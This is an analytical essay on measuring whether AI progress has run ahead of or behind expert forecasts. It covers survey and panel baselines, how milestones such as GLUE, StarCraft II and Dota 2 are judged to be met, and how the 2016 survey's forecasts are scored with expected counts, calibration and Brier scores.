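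Respondents to the 2019 survey predicted when someone would achieve each milestone and make it public, while those in 2016 predicted when it would become feasible. The change makes it easier to judge whether a forecast came true but harder to interpret a date later than the 2016 one, which might only reflect the time between a lab being able to do something and doing it. An earlier date still shows that researchers had become more optimistic, because the 2019 criterion is harder to meet. Forecasts for 13 of the 18 milestones that appeared in both surveys moved earlier. The date for writing a best-seller moved from 2059 to 2034, and the date for the Putnam competition moved 29 years earlier.

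The 2059 date for the best-seller comes from the same 2016 answers as the 2049 date in the table above. Grace and colleagues averaged the respondents' curves. Zhang and colleagues instead took the median shape parameter and the median scale parameter across respondents, and drew one curve from the two. They preferred this method partly because extreme answers affect it less and partly because some evidence suggests it gives more accurate forecasts. For the Atari milestone, it moves the 2016 forecast from 2025 to late 2033. DeepMind's Agent57 reached that milestone in 2020, about five years before the first date and more than 13 years before the second.

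*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) discusses the judgements involved in fitting the curves and combining them. A forecaster who wants to know how early a milestone came should calculate its expected date in more than one way, especially when respondents disagreed a lot.

The 2022 survey returned to the original wording, and AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) describes it as a rerun with almost identical questions. The 2023 survey kept those questions, added tasks to bring the total to 39, and drew respondents from six publication venues instead of two. Grace and colleagues found that including the wider population did not notably change the answers.

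| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2019 | 296 | 2060 (easier definition) | – |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The expected date for HLMI barely changed in six years, then moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. Over that same year, the expected dates for the 32 tasks included in both surveys moved earlier by an average of only one year, with 21 moving earlier and 11 later. Whatever led researchers to expect HLMI sooner had only a small effect on the dates they gave for particular tasks.

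The median also doesn't show how the early part of the forecast changed. Respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by about 2025 in the 2016 survey, and by 2027 in the 2023 survey. The 10% date therefore moved about two years later, even though the median moved 14 years earlier.

In 2023 the respondents gave at least even odds that by 2028 AI could build a payment-processing website from scratch, write a song that listeners could not tell from a popular musician's own, and download and fine-tune a language model by itself. They expected it would be 17 years before AI could wire a new house and 19 before it could research and write a high-quality machine-learning paper. They expected AI to produce publishable mathematics in 22 years, or about 2045, compared with 2060 in the first survey. They expected it to solve long-standing mathematical problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems,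 in 27 years.

These surveys kept every task from 2016, whether or not AI had already done it. A gamma curve starts on the date of the survey, so it can only give future dates. A milestone can therefore have a future date in the 2023 results even if AI had already reached it.

AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024. The title of its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up the respondents' view of advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". Results from surveys like this can be slow to appear. In October 2025, AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods still described the 2024 results as "coming soon", so anyone who wanted to compare progress in 2025 with those expectations had to wait until the year was nearly over.

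Who chooses to answer may also skew the results. In the comments under Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), one reader criticised the 2023 survey's 15% response rate and suspected that researchers unconcerned about AI's risks were less likely to open it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that such surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. If optimists answered more often, the survey's dates would be earlier than the whole field expects, and AI progress would look less far ahead of schedule than it was.

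### Standing panels

When each survey draws a new sample, it is hard to tell whether a change in the results comes from researchers changing their minds or from different researchers answering. A standing panel largely avoids this problem by questioning the same people repeatedly. The largest panel described here is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year project run by the Forecasting Research Institute. It collects monthly forecasts from AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and people with strong forecasting records. The expert AGI dates given earlier come from LEAP's eighth wave.

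LEAP also collects written reasons. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, analysed 1.7 million words of them to find out why people forecast fast or slow progress. When a milestone arrives early, such reasons can help a forecaster see whether people misjudged AI in general or only an obstacle specific to that task, which a survey that records only three numbers per person cannot show.

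Murphy and colleagues also separated two kinds of uncertainty. If *T* is the quantity that the experts are forecasting, the total variation in their combined forecast is

Var(T) = average of each expert's own variance + variance of the experts' means

Across all of LEAP's questions, each part accounted for roughly half. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. But according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% or more and another quarter at 30% or less. If AI solved such a problem in 2030, it would hardly surprise the first group but would go against the second group's expectations. A baseline that keeps only the median leaves out this disagreement.

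One of LEAP's questions described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected to making respondents choose among these three. Respondents to such a question cannot record an expectation that fits none of the options.

A separate problem was that the question asked for a metaprediction, a forecast of how the panel would later judge which scenario best matched events. A panellist who expected 25% of the panel to choose "rapid" was not necessarily giving rapid progress a 25% chance. They might have been certain that progress would be moderate but expected a quarter of their colleagues to judge it rapid. The blogger titotal explained in detail why it was an error to treat the answers as probabilities of the three scenarios, and the Forecasting Research Institute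 revised both its report and *Introducing LEAP*, the post that announced the panel. The original answers can still show what panellists expected the panel to conclude, but they cannot be used as such probabilities.

LEAP is a good baseline for short-term changes in expert opinion, and its repeated questions may eventually show which experts update well. Its first results date from 2025, so it cannot show whether the advances of the preceding years came earlier than experts expected.

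### Tournaments, platforms and scenarios

In a forecasting tournament, participants answer a fixed set of questions and organisers score them once the answers are known. A common measure is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. Someone who gave 30% to an event that happened scores (0.3 − 1)², or 0.49, while someone who gave it 80% scores 0.04. Scoring gives participants a reason to be accurate and lets anyone using the forecasts give more weight to those who have done well. But only questions that resolve soon can be scored in time to be useful, so a tournament is a better baseline for next year's benchmarks than for AGI.

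Some open surveys use the same kind of short-term question. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) asked people to predict scores on specific benchmarks by the end of 2025. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, so AI Digest could compare forecasts made before and after the news. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, half of the 421 respondents expected HLMI by 2030, well before the 2047 median in the 2023 researcher survey. Because this group already expected rapid progress, scores above its forecasts would be stronger evidence of fast progress than scores above a typical group's forecasts.

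Expected dates can depend more on who is asked than on any detail of the method. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of responding Anthropic staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. If AI reached that point in 2029, it would roughly match what the staff expected but surprise most of the public. Todd (*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, 2026) found a similar divide in recent forecasts. Superforecasters had expected too little progress, while company leaders had expected slightly too much.

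On public platforms such as Metaculus, people can forecast at any time and change their forecasts as news arrives. This gives a much more detailed record than an occasional survey, and the questions usually have written resolution rules. But anyone comparing a milestone's actual date with the forecasts has to choose which day's forecast to use as the baseline. By the week before a milestone is reached, the crowd may have seen leaked results or a near miss and moved its date, so almost nothing looks early compared with that forecast. Measuring progress over three years requires the forecast from three years before. The crowd on a given question may also be small, and it is self-selected.

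A written scenario gives a sequence of dated events, so its authors have to work out how one development leads to another, which a list of 32 unrelated milestones does not require. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues compared AI progress with the AI 2027 scenario. They concluded that, if estimates of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research were right, the acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario. But a scenario describes one possible path and gives no probabilities for its dates. Without a separate probability forecast, readers can't tell whether a five-month lead is a large surprise or well within what the scenario's authors considered likely.

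## Deciding whether a milestone has been reached: GLUE, StarCraft II and Dota 2

The 2019 questioner named three achievements, but the 2016 survey included a milestone for only one of them, StarCraft II, with a median forecast of six years, or 2022. It had none for Dota 2 or for GLUE, which did not exist until 2018. Only the StarCraft result could therefore be earlier than the survey's forecast, and people still disagree about whether it met the survey's wording.

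A forecaster has to settle such disagreements before comparing a milestone's arrival with its expected date. This step, called resolution, means judging whether an event has happened under its stated criteria.

### GLUE and its human score

GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation; Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) combines nine existing English tests. In two, a system judges whether a sentence is grammatical or whether a line from a film review is favourable. In three, it judges how close two sentences or questions are in meaning. The other four test inference, such as whether one sentence follows from another or which noun a pronoun refers to. The overall score is an unweighted average of the nine test scores, so a test with 146 questions counts as much as one with 391,000.

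The best model that Wang and colleagues tried scored 70.0, and they concluded that solving GLUE was "beyond the capabilities of current models and methods". This conclusion is the closest thing to an advance forecast, but it includes no date.

The human score came a year later, in *Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019). Nangia and Bowman gave crowdworkers short instructions and 20 practice examples for each test, then took the majority answer of five workers on up to 500 questions per test. Those answers averaged 87.1, while the best model on 24 May 2019 scored 83.9. On 6 June, a Microsoft model called MT-DNN reached 87.6, and by early July the top score was 88.4 (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019, *SuperGLUE*).

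So AI had passed the human score on GLUE, but Nangia and Bowman called that score a conservative estimate of how well people can do. Their workers scored 66.4 on the grammar test, while linguistics PhD students in an earlier study scored 71.3. The models had also trained on far more examples than the workers had seen. On a test of whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing, Google's language model BERT had learned from 364,000 examples and the workers from 20. When Nangia and Bowman limited BERT to 500 training examples per test, its overall score fell from 80.5 to 68.5.

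One GLUE test, which uses pronoun puzzles called Winograd schemas, may have decided whether AI beat the human score. In May 2019 the best systems did no better on this test than always giving the most common answer, which scores 65.1%, while people scored 95.9%. Within a few months researchers had raised the machine score to 90.4%, using a rule of thumb to generate extra training examples. That gain adds 2.8 points to the overall GLUE score, which is the average of nine equally weighted tests. If July's leading system scored 90.4% on this test, always giving the most common answer instead would have lowered its overall score to about 85.6, below the overall human score.

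### Shortcuts and the HANS test

GLUE may also have had the same weakness as the bar exam, which GPT-4 could pass without the abilities of a practising lawyer. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) looked for this weakness in MNLI, one of GLUE's inference tests, in which a system reads two sentences and judges whether the first implies the second. McCoy and colleagues suspected that models were using three shortcuts, so they wrote a new test, HANS, with many sentences on which the shortcuts fail.

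| Shortcut: say "yes" if the second sentence... | First sentence | Wrong conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| uses only words from the first | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| is an unbroken stretch of the first | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| is a complete grammatical unit of the first | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

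These shortcuts usually work on MNLI. Its training set has 2,158 examples that fit the first shortcut and only 261 that contradict it, so training on it puts little pressure on a model to learn anything better.

McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MNLI, including BERT, which got about 84% of MNLI's test questions right. They then tested the models on HANS, where each shortcut gives the right answer half the time. The models were nearly always right when the shortcut was right, but when it was wrong, most of their scores were below 10%, although guessing would give 50%. BERT scored 0% on simple swaps, such as whether "The doctor saw the lawyer" implies that the lawyer saw the doctor. Crowdworkers averaged 76% on HANS and were about equally accurate whether the shortcut was right or wrong, so they were probably not using the shortcuts. Three linguists averaged 97%.

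The training data seems to have been the main cause. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 examples like those in HANS to the training data, most of the models did very well on HANS. Their results were less consistent on kinds of sentences that the added examples left out.

HANS shows that a high MNLI score does not rule out shortcuts, but it tested a smaller and earlier model than the ones that passed the human score on GLUE, so it does not prove that those later models used the same shortcuts. Later models mostly overcame at least the word-overlap shortcut. *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (2023) reports that two of them scored 98–99% on HANS's word-overlap questions. However, making models bigger may not have been enough. *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (2023) cites a finding that GPT-3 did about as well on HANS as RoBERTa, a much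 smaller model, after both were trained on MNLI.

### SuperGLUE

By the time AI passed the human score on GLUE, many of the same researchers had already built a harder replacement, SuperGLUE. Its eight tests include GLUE's two hardest and others chosen from about 30 proposals. Wang and colleagues rejected tests that were already too easy for BERT and tests that people could not do without long training. Their best model scored 71.5, compared with 89.8 for people. They expected the gaps to be hard to close but again gave no date.

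Models took about 19 months to pass the human score. *DeBERTa* (2020) reports that Microsoft's 1.5-billion-parameter model of the same name scored 89.9 on 29 December 2020, and attributes the gain to making the model larger. VentureBeat's *AI models from Microsoft and Google already surpass human performance* names Google's T5 + Meena as the other model to do so by early January.

*The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) cautioned that a higher average did not mean AI had passed people on every test. DeBERTa averaged 89.9, but it beat the human score on only three of the eight tests. Its largest lead, on a reading test called MultiRC, added 1.1 points to its average, more than its overall lead of 0.1 points.

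The human score on MultiRC was probably too low. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues point out in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) that people got 18.2% of its yes-or-no judgements wrong and that nobody had published the annotators' pay. On another SuperGLUE test, workers earned $3.60 an hour. Several of the human scores are also based on only 100 questions, while the models answered the full test.

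Even the choice of which tests to average can change the result. *How not to Lie with a Benchmark* (2021) divides each DeBERTa score by the human score and averages the results, which puts DeBERTa at 0.987, just below human level. But that average includes two diagnostic tests that the official score leaves out. Averaging the same ratios over only the eight official tests gives about 1.01, just above human level.

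### AlphaStar and StarCraft II

In StarCraft II, players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time while seeing only part of the map. The survey's full wording of the milestone required an AI to beat the best human players at least 50% of the time, given a video of the screen.

DeepMind's AlphaStar first learned to imitate recorded human games. It then improved by playing against a league of other versions of itself, some of which DeepMind trained to find their opponents' weaknesses.

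In December 2018 AlphaStar beat two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, 5–0 each. DeepMind announced the results on 24 January 2019. All ten games were on one map, and both sides played Protoss, one of the game's three races, although TLO normally played another. AlphaStar received data about the units directly from the game rather than from video. It could see every visible part of the map at once, while a person has to move a camera. It made fewer actions per minute than MaNa on average, but in battles it had bursts of fast, precise control that critics thought no person could match. On the day of the announcement, MaNa beat a newer version that had to use a camera.

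DeepMind reported a stronger result in October 2019. AlphaStar still received data instead of video, but it now had a camera view and could make at most 22 actions in any five seconds, limits that TLO had approved. Playing anonymously on the game's official European server, it reached Grandmaster, the top league, with all three races and ranked above 99.8% of active players.

Whether this was early depends on which forecast we compare it with. When the 2016 survey asked how many years it would take for the StarCraft milestone to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible, the median answers were 2, 5 and 10. The six-year figure combines both ways of asking the question. If we assume the chance rose evenly between those points, the researchers gave the milestone about a 29% chance of being feasible by October 2019, so an arrival then would have been early but not astonishing.

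In January 2017 Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, gave a 50% chance that AI would beat a professional StarCraft player by the end of 2018. In *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, Brundage (2018) left that forecast open and noted that it had since become a bet. AlphaStar arrived almost exactly on time by this forecast, but beating a professional is much easier than beating the best players in the world.

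One forecaster who went through the survey's milestones in February 2023 first counted StarCraft as met. A commenter objected that AlphaStar had beaten 99.8% of players but not the champions, and that there had been no visible progress since 2019. The forecaster agreed and in March changed the judgement to "not met". The forecaster reasoned that AlphaStar had beaten professionals more than half the time, but that "the best human players" probably meant the very best, and AlphaStar had beaten the champion Joona "Serral" Sotala only when he played under heavy restrictions.

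Another commenter thought either answer was reasonable, because the survey asked only what was feasible within a year, whether or not anyone had done it. DeepMind had limited AlphaStar's speed because a computer that wins by clicking faster is not very interesting. Without that limit, AlphaStar might well have beaten the champions, and a lab could probably have trained a second system to turn the video into the data AlphaStar needed.

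I think what AlphaStar demonstrated is better read as not meeting the milestone, but the researchers could reasonably answer "probably feasible" to the question they were asked.

### OpenAI Five and Dota 2

Dota 2 is a game for two teams of five. Each player controls one character, called a hero, in a match that usually lasts around 45 minutes. A team has to cooperate and plan ahead, and the benefit of an early choice may not appear until much later.

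OpenAI Five used one neural network for each of the five heroes. It began by acting at random and learned by playing against itself for the equivalent of about 45,000 years over ten months, whereas AlphaStar started from human games. Both systems received data from the game rather than images of the screen.

In August 2018 OpenAI Five lost two matches at The International, Dota 2's world championship, one to a professional team from Brazil and one to a group of Chinese players, most of them former professionals. On 13 April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to nil. OpenAI then let the public play against it for a few days. It won 7,215 games and lost 42, a success rate of 99.4%, though a few teams found ways to beat it repeatedly.

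These games used only 17 of Dota 2's 117 heroes, which cut the number of possible five-hero teams from about 168 million to 6,188. OpenAI also removed items that let a player control several units at once. Professionals spend years learning how the full set of heroes interact, so the restrictions left some of their skill unused. OpenAI Five's win over the world champions therefore doesn't show that AI is better than people at the full game.

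The 2016 survey had no Dota 2 milestone, so it also can't be used to judge whether the result came early or late. Its respondents did expect that in about 12 years AI would match human novices at a randomly chosen computer game after less than ten minutes of play. That milestone tests how quickly AI can learn a new game, so a system that needed 45,000 years of practice at one game provides very little evidence about it.

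### Rules for resolving a milestone

It is safest to start from the milestone's exact wording, because even careful people misremember it. One reader of the 2023 assessment was going to mark speech transcription as "not met" because AI was still worse than the best professional transcribers. The survey's milestone required only the level of a typical person, and the reader withdrew the objection.

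Sometimes a milestone's wording is unclear. Another of the survey's milestones was to write simple Python programs, such as one that sorts a list, "given only" a description of a sorted list and some examples of sorting. Language models could do this by 2023, but they had trained on public code that included sorting programs. They reached the milestone if "given only" covers just what the system receives when someone asks it for a program, but not if it also covers training. Neither reading is obviously wrong, so a forecaster should do the calculation both ways and see whether the answer changes.

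A result can also meet the wording of a milestone without showing the ability the milestone was meant to track. In June 2019, AI reached the milestone "score above 87.1 on GLUE", but it still did not "understand English as well as people do". *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) criticises the way researchers came to treat GLUE as a general marker of progress in language understanding. A forecaster who cares about the second milestone should accept that AI reached the first, but should not count it as the second.

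Angry Birds shows why the difference between "feasible" and "done" matters. The survey's respondents thought AI would beat the best people at it within a few years, and gave it a 90% chance within six. Nobody had publicly done it by February 2023, probably because no leading lab had seriously tried. We shouldn't count this as a failure of AI, but we can count it as a success only by trusting someone's guess about what a lab could have done. The distinction also affects dates. If AlphaStar's result in October 2019 met the StarCraft milestone, a lab could presumably have set out to achieve it a year earlier, so it was feasible by October 2018. Respondents gave that only about a 15% chance, compared with 29% for October 2019.

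Forecasters also need to say what conditions and resources are allowed. Brundage predicted that the best systems would reach certain average scores on a set of Atari games by the end of 2017, but didn't say how much computing power they could use. He counted three such forecasts as correct, though at least two of them depended on Ape-X, a system that used much more computing power than earlier ones. Marc Bellemare, an Atari researcher whom Brundage consulted, thought all three would have failed if systems had to use the same amount of computing as before. Brundage's Brier score for the year was 0.22, slightly better than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. Counting those three forecasts as wrong would have raised his score to 0.31, which is worse than always answering 50%.

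The date of a milestone is also ambiguous when the result is kept secret at first. AlphaStar beat two professionals before the end of 2018, but the public did not find out until 24 January 2019, so Brundage's StarCraft forecast was correct only if the match date counts rather than the announcement date. Announcement dates are easier to check, but they make progress look slower than it was. Forecasters can use either date as long as they choose in advance and apply the same rule to every milestone.

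The last problem is that people often replace a milestone with a harder one after AI has reached it. It was reasonable to replace GLUE with SuperGLUE, because the best systems had nearly maxed out GLUE and it could no longer separate them. But the new tests were chosen partly because AI at the time was bad at them. Someone who always looks at the newest benchmark will therefore always find AI well short of human level, however fast it is improving. Forecasters can avoid this by recording the date the old milestone was reached and adding the harder one to the list with its own expected date.

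The opposite mistake is to lower the bar because a result is impressive, for example by counting a win over the Dota 2 world champions with only 17 heroes as a win at the full game. Forecasters should avoid both mistakes, ideally by asking someone who doesn't know the forecast to judge whether the milestone has been met.

### What the results should have changed in 2019

We can now answer the original question about whether these achievements were ahead of schedule.

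| Milestone | Forecast made beforehand | What happened | Ahead of schedule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the human score on GLUE | No date given | Passed in June 2019 | Unknown |
| Beat a professional at StarCraft | 50% by the end of 2018 | Done in December 2018, announced in January 2019 | On time |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players from video | 50% by 2021 or 2022 | Above 99.8% of players by October 2019, without video | Only on a generous reading |
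| Beat the Dota 2 world champions | Not in the 2016 survey | Done in April 2019 with 17 heroes | Unknown |

For StarCraft, we can estimate how much the disagreement matters. Suppose, as in the earlier example with four milestones, that a forecaster starts with a 20% chance that AI is moving at double speed. If AI is on schedule, the milestone had a 29% chance of being feasible by October 2019. At double speed, it had about a 64% chance, which is what the survey gave for twice as many years. Depending on how the forecaster reads a single sentence, the same games either meet the milestone and raise the probability of double speed to 36%, or fail to meet it and lower the probability to 11%.

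I think the StarCraft result should have changed AGI forecasts very little. It was one milestone out of 32, people disagreed about whether it had been reached, and AlphaStar could play only one game. There was no forecast to compare the Dota 2 result with, but it was still somewhat informative because it showed that a fairly standard learning method could handle long games and teamwork if it had enough computing power. Many people had doubted this.

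The speed of progress on GLUE deserved more attention than the human score itself. Nobody had predicted when AI would pass that score, but the people who built the benchmark knew the field well and had thought it was beyond the methods of 2018. AI passed it about 14 months later. Such quick progress was a reason to expect faster progress in language, even for someone who knew about HANS and did not believe the models understood English as well as people.

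With hindsight, the language results were also closer to how AI later developed. Wang and colleagues noted in 2019 that the leading systems all learned from huge amounts of ordinary text, then adapted to particular tasks. One of the early models on GLUE was OpenAI's GPT, which scored 72.8 and whose successors led to ChatGPT. AlphaStar and OpenAI Five had no comparable general-purpose successors, although reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method behind both, later became an important part of training language models.

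A forecaster in 2019 could already see that the same basic approach was improving question answering, inference and several other language tasks, while each game system had to be trained for its own game. They could reasonably have given the language results more weight for that reason, even without knowing what would come next.

The scores were a much poorer guide than the method behind them. Declerck and colleagues report that ChatGPT, without training specifically for the test, scored 58.0 on a SuperGLUE test of cause and effect. The best specialised system scored 99.4, and guessing would have scored 50. Ranking systems by that test would have put ChatGPT far behind models that few people outside the field have heard of.

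## Measuring whether progress is ahead of or behind the forecasts

A forecaster can learn little about the pace of AI from one milestone, especially one as disputed as StarCraft. The 2016 survey had 32 milestones, and Levermore (2023) scored all of them about six and a half years after the researchers answered. The published table is detailed enough for anyone to recalculate the results, so it is a good example of how the usual measures work.

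Respondents had given the years by which each milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible, meaning that a leading lab could reach it within a year. To allow for that year, Levermore compared what they expected to be feasible by February 2022, after five and a half years, with what had been publicly achieved by February 2023.

By that test, AI had reached ten milestones. It had won at poker, written simple Python, sorted very long lists, transcribed speech, grouped pictures of unfamiliar objects, shown a filmed scene from a new angle and explained a game-playing machine's moves. The other three milestones were kinds of question answering. Many of these judgments were close, and Levermore gave a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 15 milestones.

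### Expected count and actual count

The simplest measure compares the number of milestones AI has reached with the number the forecasts implied. If *p₁* is the chance that the first milestone arrives by the cutoff, *p₂* the chance for the next one, and so on, the expected count is

E = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

This holds even when the milestones depend on one another. Respondents gave only three dates per milestone, so someone has to estimate the probabilities between those dates. Levermore did this by eye, putting 4 milestones at 5%, 14 at 15%, 6 at 30%, 5 at 55%, 2 at 80% and 1 at 90%. Across the 32 milestones, these probabilities add up to 9.35, or about 9.

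Another way is to assume that each chance rises evenly from one stated date to the next. Respondents gave the Angry Birds milestone a 50% chance by year 4 and 90% by year 6, so it had an 80% chance by year 5.5 and adds 0.8 to the count. A song good enough for the US Top 40 had a 10% chance by year 5 and 50% by year 10, so it adds 0.14. The 32 milestones add up to 9.2.

Ten milestones arrived against an expected 9.2, which is very close to schedule. If the milestones were independent, the variance of the count would be the sum of p(1 − p), or 4.9, for a standard deviation of 2.2. Any count from 7 to 11 would then have been unremarkable. The true range is wider because one chatbot can reach several milestones at once, so they are not independent.

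### Calibration

A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. The table groups the milestones by their forecast chance of happening by the cutoff. The average chances assume, as before, that the chance rises evenly between dates.

| Chance by the cutoff | Milestones | Average chance | Reached | Share reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
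| Below 10% | 4 | 5% | 0 | 0% |
| 10–49% | 20 | 20% | 6 | 30% |
| 50–89% | 7 | 59% | 3 | 43% |
| 90% or more | 1 | 90% | 1 | 100% |

AI reached a larger share of the milestones that the researchers thought more likely. It reached more of the doubtful milestones than they expected and fewer of the likely ones, but the groups are too small to support strong conclusions from this. In a group of seven, changing the verdict on one milestone moves the share by 14 percentage points.

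Good calibration also doesn't require much knowledge. AI reached 10 of the 32 milestones, so someone who gave each one a 31% chance would have been perfectly calibrated without knowing which ones would come first.

### Brier score

As a formula, the Brier score is

B = (1/n) × the sum of (p − o)² over all n milestones

Here *o* is 1 if AI reached the milestone and 0 if it did not. Levermore rounded each chance down to the nearest one the researchers had given, so a milestone between its 10% and 50% dates counted as 10%. Chances below 10% also counted as 10%. AI reached six milestones that had a 10% forecast, and each added 0.81 to the total. Seven milestones had a 50% forecast and added 0.25 each, whether or not AI reached them. The other 19 added 0.01 each. The total is 6.80, which divided by the 32 milestones gives 0.21.

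Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, so the researchers did somewhat better than that. A tougher comparison is with someone who knew only that about 9.2 of the 32 milestones would arrive and gave each a 29% chance. That person would have scored 0.22, the same as the researchers if their chances rise evenly between dates instead of being rounded down. By this measure, the researchers' beliefs about particular milestones added almost no accuracy beyond knowing the total.

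The score is also sensitive to single verdicts. The first version of the analysis, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* (2023), gave a score of 0.19. Two verdicts then changed. StarCraft went from met to not met, which didn't affect the score because its forecast was 50%. Explaining a machine's moves went from not met to met, and because its forecast was 10%, that change alone raised the score to 0.21. Ten milestones were counted as met in both versions.

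### The stretch test

The stretch test estimates how far off the forecast dates were, which none of the measures above shows directly. It multiplies the time until every forecast date by the same factor and scores the forecasts again. If they score best when the times are multiplied by 1.5, AI progress has probably been slower than the forecasters expected, and if they score best when the times are divided by 1.5, it has probably been faster.

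| | Dates 1.5 times later | Dates as forecast | Dates 1.5 times sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score, Levermore's method | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Brier score, chances rising evenly | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Expected count, chances rising evenly | 4.9 | 9.2 | 15.1 |

For the later dates, Levermore's summary gives 0.26 and the detailed results give 0.27. Recalculating the 0.29 for sooner dates from the published table gives about 0.25. Shifting the dates by a smaller factor, 1.2, gave scores of 0.25 for later dates and 0.24 for sooner ones. Levermore took the results as a slight reason to trust the researchers' dates and to distrust dates more than 1.5 times nearer or further away.

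The original dates do better than the later ones by either method, but the advantage is slight. Rounding exaggerates it by counting a chance that falls from 50% to 49% as 10%. When the chances rise evenly, the margin is only about 0.01.

The expected counts are further apart, and ten milestones reached fits the forecast dates much better than either alternative. But if the most generous judge is right and AI has reached 15, that count fits dates 1.5 times sooner almost exactly. Uncertainty about what counts as reaching a milestone is therefore nearly as large as the difference the test is meant to detect.

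### Opposite errors in different fields

An accurate total can hide large errors that cancel out. Levermore thought AI had moved faster than forecast in text generation and coding, and slower in games and robotics. Splitting the expected count by field shows how large these errors were.

| Field | Milestones | Expected by the cutoff | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing, answering questions and programming | 8 | 2.2 | 6 |
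| Games | 7 | 3.3 | 1 |
| Robotics | 3 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Speech, images, translation, music, mathematics and physics | 14 | 2.8 | 3 |
| All | 32 | 9.2 | 10 |

If the forecasts were right and the milestones independent, AI would have had less than a 1% chance of reaching six or more of the eight milestones in the first row, and about a 4% chance of reaching no more than one game milestone. These figures overstate how surprising the results are, because the milestones in each row share methods and whoever groups them already knows which forecasts were wrong. Even so, "on schedule" describes the period poorly, because AI ran far ahead of the forecasts in language and programming and fell well behind them in games.

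To test whether the researchers knew which milestones would come first, Levermore also shuffled their forecasts at random among the milestones. The shuffled forecasts scored 0.31, much worse than the real ones, but that was a single shuffle, and the average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27. The researchers' ordering was better than a random one, but giving every milestone the same probability would have scored about as well as their forecasts.

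The split is more useful than the total to a forecaster interested in AGI, because general-purpose models reached most of the language and programming milestones.

### Milestones AI has not reached yet

In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander compared the year AI reached each milestone with the date by which researchers had given it a 50% chance of doing so. Six milestones came later than that date and six came earlier. Only Angry Birds missed the date by which the researchers were 90% sure AI would reach it. Alexander called this accuracy "mind-boggling".

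The equal counts of six early milestones and six outstanding ones are less informative than they look, because most of the milestones were not due yet. In 2023, a milestone due in 2026 could already have been reached early but could not yet be late. Of the 21 milestones in Alexander's table that were due in 2024 or later, AI had reached six, and nobody could know whether the other 15 would be late. Of the 11 due by 2023, AI had reached two on time and three up to a year late, and six were outstanding.

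Averaging only the milestones AI had reached would make progress look favourable even if AI were exactly on schedule, because it leaves out every milestone that was overdue. People often make this mistake when they argue from a list of recent breakthroughs. Here it gives a very different answer: the 11 milestones Alexander counted as reached arrived an average of 2.1 years before their 50% dates. Levermore counted 10, because the two disagreed about high-school essays.

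Adding the overdue milestones helps, but their full delays are still unknown. The Angry Birds milestone was forecast for 2020 and AI had not reached it by 2023, so it was at least three years late. If a forecaster records such a delay, which statisticians call censored, as exactly three years, AI progress will look faster than it is. The expected count avoids this problem because it adds up every milestone's forecast probability of arriving by the cutoff, whether or not AI has reached it.

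### Doubts from the 2022 panel

About 94% of the people who answered the 2022 rerun of the survey were new. Alexander found that nine milestones had arrived before this panel's 50% dates and none had arrived late. None could have been late yet, since the panel's earliest 50% date was 2024. The early arrivals are more troubling, because the panel had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening by the time they did.

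AI had reached some of the milestones before the survey began. In 2019 a program called Pluribus beat professional poker players, including a World Series of Poker champion, but the 2022 panel expected AI to be good enough to win the World Series in 2027. Alexander dates AI's ability to group images and write simple Python programs to 2021, but the panel expected both in 2025.

Respondents may have assumed that a survey would not ask about something AI had already done. But Alexander points to five other milestones that AI reached only with ChatGPT, about three months after the survey closed. The panel had expected these to take five, four, five, ten and nine years. Across the whole list, the correlation between the expected and actual order of the milestones was only 0.1 to 0.2.

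Alexander suspects that many respondents gave a number of years that sounded reasonable rather than a real forecast. For a moderately hard task, "about six years" sounds reasonable whenever the question is asked. Between 2016 and 2022, the typical milestone's predicted date moved three years later. It would not have moved if respondents had kept predicting the same calendar year, and it would have moved six years if they had kept giving the same number of years. If he is right, the 2016 panel did well partly by luck, because its answers happened to match the progress that followed.

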